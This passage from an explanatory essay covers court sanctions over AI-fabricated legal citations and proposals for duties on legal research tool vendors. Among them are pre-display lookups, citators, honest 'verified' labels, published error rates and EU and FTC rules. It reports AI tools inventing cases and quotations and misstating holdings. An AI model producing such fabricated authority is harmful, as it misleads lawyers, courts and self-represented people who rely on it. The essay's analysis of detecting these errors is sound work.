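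The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, dealt with a similar explanation in February 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in a reply brief signed by Heather Hersh. Nearly all the errors concerned real cases. For example, Hersh had cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing sanctions against a lawyer, when it affirmed them.

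Hersh told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the false quotations. She had also named vLex and Casetext, which the court described as generative AI products, noting that Casetext has since become CoCounsel. Elrod did not decide whether either had produced the errors, but wrote that if one had, Hersh's account was misleading because it did not mention AI. The court ordered her to pay $2,500 and indicated that it would probably have imposed less if she had been candid.

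Elrod also ruled out ignorance of AI's risks as an excuse. The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It decided against the rule because existing duties required accurate filings.

### Real cases with false descriptions

The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows why deleting a false quotation is not enough. According to Brinsa, after opponents exposed fabricated quotations in a lawyer's brief, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the same inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

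The court's July 2026 order in *Leiske v. Kidd* supports this account. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) gave the example of *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*. The corrected brief still cited that case for the idea that fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organizations they serve. *Perconti* concerns the personal use of corporate money and does not contain that idea.

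Brinsa adds that the cited cases were all real. In the July order, the lawyer, Richard Rollo, made that claim, but Will herself referred to "non-existent citations" and misrepresentations. At least *Perconti* is real, so the example does show a false description of an existing case.

Rollo first attributed the failure to a paralegal's review. Will replied that a lawyer cannot delegate the duties of candor and reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. She ordered him to explain whether lawyers had verified the cited text and whether he had personally read the opinions when he corrected the brief. Her questions concerned whether the brief quoted the opinions accurately and whether they supported its claims, as well as whether they existed.

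The edit may also have made the error harder for software to catch. Without quotation marks, a misquotation becomes a misrepresentation of content, and GPT-5 missed a larger share of misrepresentations than of misquotations in tests by Liu and colleagues.

In November 2026, the court ordered Rollo, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 himself. Delaware's version of Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Will found that they were. Brinsa reports that the firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. These precautions reduced the firm's liability but did not stop the false descriptions from reaching the court.

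His clients' February win in the underlying dispute did not protect him. Courts also do not readily accept that such errors are clerical. Steptoe's *AI Hallucination Sanctions* reports that in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* over nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. The judges rejected the explanation that the errors were typos.

### Lawyers who sign for others

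A lawyer from another state can get permission to appear in a single case, usually together with a local lawyer. In *Withers*, a fee dispute between a lawyer and the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, each side had one out-of-state lawyer and one local lawyer. The out-of-state lawyers used AI and did not check the results, and the local lawyers signed the filings without reviewing them. Judge Sharion Aycock found that all four had violated Rule 11, because a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check filings to technology or to a colleague.

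Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026 and barred the two from out of state from the district's courts for two years, according to Steptoe. One of those two, Kathleen Wilson, said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Wilson had filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy case two months after the hearing on her conduct.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient with a local lawyer in November 2026. The judge found that three lawyers, including the local one, had violated professional conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In deciding the penalty, the judge considered that the local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute and had taken responsibility for the errors anyway.

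Rule 11 gives some basis for treating such lawyers differently. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 noted that what counts as a reasonable inquiry may depend on how much time the signer had and whether the signer relied on another lawyer. But it is hard to see how either factor could excuse a signer who did not read the brief at all.

### Opponents who fail to notice

Neither side in *Withers* noticed the other's invented cases before the court did. Rule 11 does not require a lawyer to check the opponent's citations, though a lawyer who ignores them serves the client poorly.

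In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal wrote that it would not normally have published such a routine employment appeal, but did so because nearly all the legal quotations in the opening brief (21 of 23) were fabricated, as the extract in APTA (2025) shows. The court fined the lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, $10,000, payable to the court. It declined to make him pay the other side's legal fees, in part because the other side had not reported the fabrications and apparently learned of them only from the court.

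This gives lawyers a financial reason to check an opponent's brief but does not require them to. Liu and colleagues object that unchecked citations shift work to opponents, law clerks and judges, whom courts consider poorly placed to do it. Will removed one obstacle in *Leiske* by holding that lawyers who find fabrications may go straight to the court, rejecting Rollo's complaint that they should have spoken to him first.

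Mostafavi wrote the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve them, and ran the result through other AI programs to look for errors. He did not read the final text before filing it. The judges responded that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". An automated check can help a lawyer find errors, but by this standard it cannot replace reading the case.

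### England, New South Wales and Ontario

The leading English case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The judges called it extraordinary that the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research.

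The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' case law website or a reputable publisher's database. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. The duty covers advice to clients as well as court documents, while Rule 11 covers only papers presented to a court.

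English courts can order a lawyer to pay costs, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt of court proceedings or, in the most serious cases, refer the matter to the police. In *Ayinde*, the judges found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but referred her to her regulator instead. They also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to prevent such errors.

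English lawyers may also face pressure to use AI. In July 2026, a British legal taskforce warned that lawyers could be liable for declining to use AI, according to Steptoe's *Courts Are Sanctioning Lawyers Who Use AI Carelessly*.

A court practice note requiring citation checks took effect in New South Wales, Australia, in February 2025. An author who uses generative AI to prepare written submissions must state in them that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the proceedings. These three requirements roughly match existence, fidelity and support. The author may not rely solely on a generative AI tool for the check. This restriction is sensible because automated checkers often accept a page that is on the right subject but does not support the claim.

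Ontario adopted a narrower rule in December 2024. The person who signs a factum, the written argument in a Canadian case, must certify that every authority listed in it is authentic, whether or not anyone used AI. A case is presumed authentic if it appears on a court website, with a commercial publisher or on CanLII, Canada's free case law database. A lawyer could honestly sign this certificate even if the factum cited real cases that did not support its claims, though other duties would still apply.

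### People without lawyers

Professional conduct rules do not bind people who represent themselves, but Rule 11 does, because it covers any "unrepresented party". The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks court orders on AI, lists one in which the judge told a self-represented plaintiff that she had to comply with Rule 11 whether or not she had used AI. In another case, cited in *Fletcher*, a federal court in Mississippi made a self-represented man pay Amazon's costs of responding to his fabricated citations.

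Judges have some room to be lenient. What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, and one factor judges consider when choosing a sanction is whether the person had legal training. In *An v. Archblock, Inc*, Will (2025) considered a man's motion that contained incorrect citations and cited real authorities that did not support his points. She denied the motion and warned him but imposed no sanction. She also ordered him to identify any AI-generated parts of future filings and certify that a person had checked them, according to Ropes & Gray.

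Such a certificate would probably make some people check citations who otherwise would not, but it would not give them the tools or knowledge to check well. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers often lack access to commercial legal databases and may not know that AI can invent cases. They can look up many cases on free sites such as CourtListener, but those sites are incomplete, and recognizing a dissent or an overruled case requires some legal knowledge.

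### False citations in courts' own orders

Judges and their staff also use AI, and a false citation in an order can do more damage than one in a brief, because the order has legal force. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in southern Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. According to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley (2025), the order misquoted the law, named parties who were not in the case and referred to declarations by four people who did not appear in it.

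The state's lawyers asked the court to clarify the order, and Wingate replaced it. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the draft had gone out before its final review. He said a second clerk would now review every draft and his staff would attach printed copies of all cited cases.

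In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated Wingate's later, longer-lasting injunction and reassigned the case to another judge. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that Wingate's orders also contained fabricated quotations and a nonexistent case. The appeals court called the errors "extraordinarily grave", according to Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'*.

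False citations can also reach an order through a party's lawyer. In 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam* vacated an order in a divorce case because the trial court had relied on two invented cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign. The special master in *Lacey* wrote that he at first found the false authorities persuasive and almost included them in his ruling.

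Rule 11 covers lawyers and parties, so a court cannot use it to sanction a judge. The usual remedy for a judge's citation error is for a party to appeal or ask for a correction, which takes time and money and works only if the party notices the error.

### What these duties leave out

These duties rarely specify how thorough a check must be. *It is certainly no longer so* (2026), a blog post about *Withers*, notes that Rule 11 does not state that the signer has read the cited cases. Courts have inferred some duty to read from the requirement of a reasonable inquiry, and *Noland* is unusually explicit about that duty. But even "personally read and verified" leaves open whether the lawyer must read the whole opinion or only the cited page. It is also unclear whether a lawyer who checks that *Reynolds* is good law must check *Casey* too, which would be necessary to catch the abortion-law error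 described earlier.

Rule 11 also allows arguable readings. A lawyer who reads *Haymond*, the divided Supreme Court decision on sentencing, and argues for a broad interpretation has probably complied, even if most judges would disagree. This protects lawyers who try to change the law. It also means that sanctions fall mostly on people who skipped the check, rather than on those who read the case and honestly misunderstood it.

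Rule 11 applies only when someone presents a paper to a court. If a tenant reads a generated answer and wrongly concludes that it is too late to sue, nobody has a duty under the rule to check the citations. A lawyer who gives a client the same answer has a duty of competence, but no judge or opponent will normally see the advice.

None of these rules binds the company that made the research tool. Under Opinion 512, lawyers should understand the tools they use, but the opinion cannot require a vendor to publish error rates or show the passage behind a citation. In *Fletcher*, the court searched extensively for the source of Hersh's quotations. It did not need to establish whether a commercial product had produced them, because she was responsible for the brief either way.

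## What duties legal research tools should carry

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both tell lawyers to check what AI research tools produce. In *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It*, Colbert (2026) writes for Thomson Reuters that a lawyer who uses AI is "still the one responsible". Whether the companies should also have duties depends mostly on which errors they can prevent more easily than a lawyer can.

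### Lawyers, vendors or both

There are good reasons to hold the lawyer alone responsible. The court always knows whom to question, and the lawyer can't assume a vendor has done the reading. In *Withers*, the lawyers relied on colleagues or on AI, and nobody checked. The lawyer also knows facts that the vendor may not, such as whether the answer about dying declarations is for a civil suit or a robbery trial.

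But many users have no lawyer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority of the writers compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users to assess the advice before acting on it. Most did not mention any check. Some may have checked without writing about it, so the study can't show how many people don't check.

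One argument for a shared duty is that vendors can fix errors more efficiently than individual lawyers can. A lawyer who notices that Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the holding in *Robers* corrects one brief, while Thomson Reuters can fix the problem for every later user. The vendor can also learn from far more answers and complaints than any one customer sees. Williams (2026) studied the AI rules and guidance of New York's courts and bar associations in *From Process to Evidence*, and calls the present arrangement a "misallocation". The rules tell lawyers to understand each tool's limits, and guidance for legal aid groups tells them to track their own error rates. Each group then runs a small test in its own way, so nobody can compare the results.

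*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) adds that invented law is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch. Foreseeability matters because negligence generally depends on whether someone took reasonable care to avoid harm they could foresee. But the argument also applies to lawyers, who have had ample warning since *Mata*.

A court can hold the signer fully responsible for a brief while the vendor owes its customers a reliable lookup of each case, just as drivers are responsible for speeding even though carmakers must supply a working speedometer. According to LexisNexis' *AI Traceability and Verification* (2026), telling lawyers to supervise AI more carefully is only "partially right", because a plausible false citation can slip past a human reviewer. The company recommends tools with built-in checks and sells such tools itself. In their statements, neither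 LexisNexis nor Colbert offers to cover a lawyer's losses when such a check fails.

### Whether checking cancels out the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any efficiency gained from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). If it is right, careful lawyers have little reason to use these tools. A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the paper offers no new empirical evidence and that firms adopt AI for the parts of a file where it helps.

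A lawyer who researches by hand also has to read the cases. Reading therefore counts against the tool only when it adds sources that the lawyer would not otherwise have used. In this invented example, reading a case takes four minutes, one in five of the tool's citations is bad, and replacing a bad one takes five minutes:

| Minutes spent | By hand, 10 cases | With AI, 10 cases | With AI, 25 cases |
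|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Reading them | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Replacing bad citations | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Writing | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 145 |

The tool nearly halves the work when it cites ten cases and adds 15 minutes when it cites 25. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj doubts that automated checks eliminate the time spent checking, because the checker may also be unreliable and opaque. That is a good reason not to let software replace reading the cases, but software can still make the reading faster. If showing the relevant passage cut the checking time to two minutes per case, the 25-case answer would take 95 minutes. The paradox is therefore also a reason to require features that speed up checking.

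Some of the verification work is harder to reduce. Williams points out that reviewing an answer can't reveal a controlling case that the tool missed, because the text gives no sign of it. Checking individual citations doesn't help, so the lawyer has to repeat the research to find the case.

### Checks before the answer appears

A tool should look up every case and statute before displaying it. This would catch invented cases like those in *Mata*, as well as real citation numbers attached to the wrong case name. The lookup costs very little for a company that owns a large legal database, but it is less reliable for a start-up that depends on free data. CourtListener's lookup, for example, could not find 132 correct citations, and a tool that deleted all of them would have removed real authority. A tool should therefore be allowed to display a citation it can't find, if it also shows the reader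 which database it searched and that the search failed.

A duty to warn about overruled or repealed authority would catch a direct citation to *Casey*. Colbert writes that Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, runs throughout CoCounsel's research process and also warns of proposed changes to statutes. LexisNexis has built its citator, Shepard's, into its AI product too. Smaller companies would find this duty harder to meet. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener doesn't record whether a case is still good law, so these companies would have to build a citator or license one, perhaps from a competitor. A strict rule could therefore protect the largest vendors from competition. A fairer minimum would let a tool without a citator state plainly that it has not checked whether the case is still good law.

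Even a good citator would not have caught the error with *Reynolds*, the abortion case that described the since-overruled *Casey* test, because no court had overturned *Reynolds* itself. A tool could catch more such errors by also running the citator on every case mentioned in the passage it relies on. Some of the warnings would be irrelevant, since opinions often mention overruled cases only as history.

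The strictest proposal is to withhold any answer that fails a check. *Closing the Loop* (2026) recommends a design in which a language model proposes an answer and a separate verifier decides whether to release it. This design can use an unreliable model as long as the verifier is reliable. It works in mathematics, where a proof checker can accept or reject each step, but the paper acknowledges that legal questions often have competing interpretations. A program can determine whether a quotation appears on a page, but it cannot settle how broadly *Haymond* applies.

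An automated judge would check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for, and its false alarms would add up. Suppose all 20 citations in an answer are good, and the tool withholds the answer if the judge flags any of them. If the judge's mistakes were independent, only about 6% of such answers would reach the user at the 13.1% false positive rate that Verma measured for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning (0.869²⁰ ≈ 0.06). At Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.1%, 43% would.

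Withholding material that fails a check is better suited to checks that a program can do almost perfectly, such as matching a quotation. The tool should then remove the claim along with its citation, because removing only the citation would leave the reader with an unsupported sentence and no sign that it failed the check.

Princeton CITP also suggests that a model should decline legal questions it can't handle, or automatically pass high-stakes ones to a stronger model. Refusing has a downside, because low-income Americans get too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a figure Williams cites. Passing the question to a stronger model would help them more, but the company would have to pay for it, even for users of a free service.

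### What the reader should see

Showing the exact passage beside each claim would help readers catch errors that a lookup can't, such as a reversed holding. In February 2026, Thomson Reuters launched a feature called Verify, which, according to Colbert, displays every assertion in a research report next to the relevant source passages.

The software must copy the passage directly from the source. When Verma had GPT-5 check citations, the model quoted a sentence that was not on the page, so a passage retyped by a model would be weak evidence. The main objection is that an accurate excerpt can still mislead, as one from the background section of *Byrd* would. A link to the full opinion would help, as would a note on whether the excerpt comes from the court's reasoning, a party's argument or a dissent, though models are imperfect at recognizing these parts of an opinion.

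Tools should also mark the claims they have not checked. A claim may have no citation, its source may be unavailable, or the checker may have run out of time, as GPT-5 did on nearly a third of the LePhantomCite excerpts. The mark is very easy to add, but readers may start to ignore it if it appears on most sentences. Leaving it off sentences that need no authority, such as facts supplied by the client, would make the remaining marks more useful.

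### What a "verified" label should state

A label that confirms only that a cited source exists could lead to more bad citations reaching the court. Suppose a tool produces 100 citations, including four that are invented and six that are real but don't support their claims. If lawyers read a random half of the citations and recognize every bad one they read, five bad citations reach the court on average.

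An existence check then removes the four invented cases, and the tool labels the other 96 "verified", including six bad citations. If the label reassures lawyers so much that they read fewer than one in six of the citations, more than five of the six bad ones will reach the court. Nobody has measured how much such labels change what lawyers read, so it is unclear how likely this is.

Vendors already use "verified" in several senses. LexisNexis writes that the standard for the term in legal AI "is still being defined in real time". It sets a high standard itself, saying that a citation system should confirm that a case exists, says what the AI claims and remains good law. Colbert describes Thomson Reuters's "citation ledger" as confirming that the AI read each source. That check is useful, but a model can read a case and still misstate it, as Westlaw's tool did with *Bragg*.

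A label should identify each check, the database and date, and whether software or a person did the checking. It should also list the checks that nobody did. For example:

> We found this case in our database on December 1, 2026. The quotation matches page 322. Software checked whether the case supports this claim, but it misses about 1 in 6 misdescribed cases. We did not check how other courts later treated the case.

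A full account of what the tool checked is much longer than "verified", and many users won't read all of it. A tool could show a short form such as "case exists, support not checked" and put the details behind a link. Each claim should have its own label, because a label on a whole answer doesn't show the reader which sentence still needs checking.

### Records, error rates and outside tests

A record of checks can help people find out how a bad citation got through, although it does not catch the citation itself. In *Fletcher*, for example, the court never established which tool, if any, had produced the fabricated quotations. Williams recommends recording enough to reconstruct the prompt, the documents and the version of the tool. The record should also include the result of each check and the date of the database.

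The best objection concerns confidentiality, because a lawyer's prompts can reveal the client's strategy. Williams cites a New York decision that gives a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation. Customers could keep these records themselves, so the vendor wouldn't hold a collection of client secrets.

Records can also replace checking. One of the law firms in *Withers* had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but its lawyer still filed invented cases. Williams argues that policies and documented workflows can create an illusion of diligence when nobody knows how often a tool fails or how often reviewers catch its failures.

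Published error rates would help with that problem. Williams wants evidence on how often each kind of failure occurs, how serious it is and how likely a person is to catch it. A single accuracy figure doesn't provide any of this. A lawyer who knew that a tool rarely invented cases but often omitted exceptions could spend less time checking that cases exist and more time reading.

A vendor could produce useful error rates with fairly little work. If 2% of a tool's citations misdescribe their source, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes a random sample of about 750 citations, or about 38 hours of reading at three minutes each. The vendor would have to repeat the work for different kinds of question and after major updates, but otherwise each customer would have to do it.

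Vendors can choose easy questions and lenient definitions. These choices may explain part of the gap between Thomson Reuters's own accuracy figure and the one from Magesh and colleagues. Vendors should therefore disclose their definitions, their graders' instructions, the version they tested, and either their questions or how they sampled them. Companies that report honestly may look worse than competitors that don't, which is a reason to prefer a common rule to voluntary reports.

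Outside tests would make the figures more credible, but the largest vendors have often stayed out of them. Vals AI's first report on legal tools, in February 2025, covered tasks such as summarizing documents. LexisNexis opted out of it, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Some vendors had signed up for a planned legal research section but chose not to take part when it became a separate study, published that October. A vendor may withdraw for reasons unrelated to its results, but if the weaker products tend to leave, the published scores will make the market look better than it is. Testers should ask vendors to commit before testing begins and report which ones leave afterward.

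Vendors can fairly complain that test results age quickly. Vals AI published its October report about three months after collecting the answers. Williams cites a proposal for rerunning a benchmark every quarter, which would help. The questions would also have to change, because testers reveal them to a vendor when they type them into its product. Magesh and colleagues point out that a company could then fix those errors without fixing their cause.

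Magesh and colleagues suggest the face recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards agency, as a model for testing legal research tools. They note that audits run by vendors of face recognition and hiring software failed to find serious problems. A large law firm can test a product privately, as Paul Weiss did with the legal AI tool Harvey, but a legal aid office usually can't afford to. Paul Weiss published no quantitative results. A modest first step would be to let any subscriber test a product and publish the results. Vendors would risk little beyond bad publicity.

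### Where existing law stops

Some laws already apply to tool makers. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its product worked at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

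The FTC's commissioners approved the final order against DoNotPay 5–0 on January 16, 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence, and the FTC describes the ban as covering claims that the service can substitute for any professional service.

The order binds only DoNotPay, but it shows what could happen to other vendors that make untested claims. A "verified" label that means only that a case exists might also be deceptive if customers reasonably took it to mean that the case supports the claim. This approach is limited because a company that promises nothing about accuracy has made no claim for the FTC to test and doesn't have to measure its error rate.

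Competitors can also sue over misleading advertisements under the Lanham Act, a federal law. Magesh and colleagues warn that vendors who claim to avoid hallucinations without defining the term may face such suits. They quote a Thomson Reuters executive who said in a February 2024 interview that the design of Westlaw's AI tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Software contracts often disclaim any guarantee of accuracy and cap damages. A law firm that accepts such terms may be unable to recover from the vendor a fine caused by a false citation. The terms do not stop a regulator from acting on a deceptive advertisement. Large firms may be able to negotiate a guarantee that, for example, every case displayed exists, but a lawyer working alone usually has to accept the standard terms.

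Clients tend to have a contract with the professional rather than the toolmaker. According to the University of Auckland article, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with allegedly AI-generated mistakes. To recover any of that money from a software company, Deloitte would have to rely on its own contract with that company.

Negligence claims are less predictable. Magesh and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that was held liable for false information from its chatbot. That customer had little reason to doubt the airline's own account of its policy. A research vendor could argue that a lawyer, who has a professional duty to check sources, should not have relied on the tool alone. This defense would be weaker against a member of the public using a consumer product.

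The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between tools for courts and tools for lawyers. It puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including automatic logs and a statement of accuracy in the instructions. The list of such systems, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes those intended for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf" to research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The reasons, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*, include the right to a fair trial and the risk of bias and errors. This entry does not cover a tool meant only for lawyers, even if its errors reach a judge.

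The Commission's examples show that the details matter even for courts:

| Tool used by a court | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Analyzes the facts of a case, then selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Searches a database by keyword or general area of law | Outside this category |
| Searches a public case law database in ordinary language and summarizes the results | In the category, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
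| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it missed | In the category, but exempt as a check on completed human work |

These examples come from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. A citation checker that a judge runs on a finished draft resembles the last example, so it might also be exempt, although the Commission does not discuss such a tool. Summaries can contain serious errors, so the exemption for public search tools seems generous if judges rely on them without opening the decisions.

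A company may sell the same product to courts and law firms. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* describes draft guidance under which the maker of a multi-purpose system faces the stricter duties unless it consistently excludes high-risk uses in its documentation, marketing and contracts. A vendor could therefore avoid those duties by telling courts not to use its product for high-risk purposes.

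The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 8, amended the AI Act. The duties for high-risk systems on this list will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The EU's new product liability rules apply sooner. Member states must put them into national law by December 9, 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and they cover products placed on the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

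The directive excludes most of the harm that false citations cause, because purely financial loss does not trigger liability. A tenant who misses a deadline because of a false answer usually loses only money, and so does a lawyer fined by a court. The directive also compensates people rather than companies and excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, so a law firm could not claim for corrupted case files.

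The directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Lawyers could argue over whether a generated answer is information or part of how the software works, but the limit on financial loss will often make that question irrelevant. Claims based on contract or fault remain possible under national law.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. One gap is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. Legal research products often have this problem, since one company may supply the language model and another the database.

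*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist groups were divided in October 2026 over bringing such rules back. A Green member argued that when a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative". Product liability already covers the injuries and property damage that an exploding charger causes, but a new law would help victims of false legal answers only if it also covered financial loss.

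### Free access to case law

People can check a citation only if they can open the source. US court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has all of them. Liu and colleagues note that PACER, the federal courts' official records system, charges by the page, and that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. They warn that if courts punish people for false citations without giving them a way to check, people without lawyers may give up on AI altogether.

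Canada has a better starting point. CanLII, the nonprofit database that Ontario's certification rule relies on, belongs to the country's law societies. It offers free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, and its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In a 2025 decision, an Ontario human rights tribunal could therefore write that checking whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge can't reasonably assume that checking is so easy. Canada's advantage is mostly in confirming that a case exists, though, and a person who finds the case on CanLII still has to understand it.

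Princeton CITP proposes that US courts provide free access to all case reporters and to official versions of opinions. This would give people and software the page numbers that free copies often lack. A public service would also need some form of citator to show whether a case is still good law, and a citator takes continuing work to maintain.

Princeton CITP also recommends that courts explain the risk of invented citations to people without lawyers and give them tools for checking. New Jersey's guide for them, dated December 2024, doesn't mention AI. Courts could also screen documents automatically at or before filing, so people could correct errors before an opponent or judge relied on them. A clerk would still have to review the results, because even Claude Code, the most precise agent in the LePhantomCite tests, was wrong in about a quarter of its flags. A court that automatically rejected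 flagged filings would turn away people who had cited real cases correctly.

CanLII gives people a free and easy way to check citations, but it did not allow automated agents when Princeton CITP described it, so an open-source checker could not use it. Automated traffic costs CanLII money, and it may have other reasons for the restriction. It could still let approved checkers look up individual citations without allowing mass copying of the whole collection.
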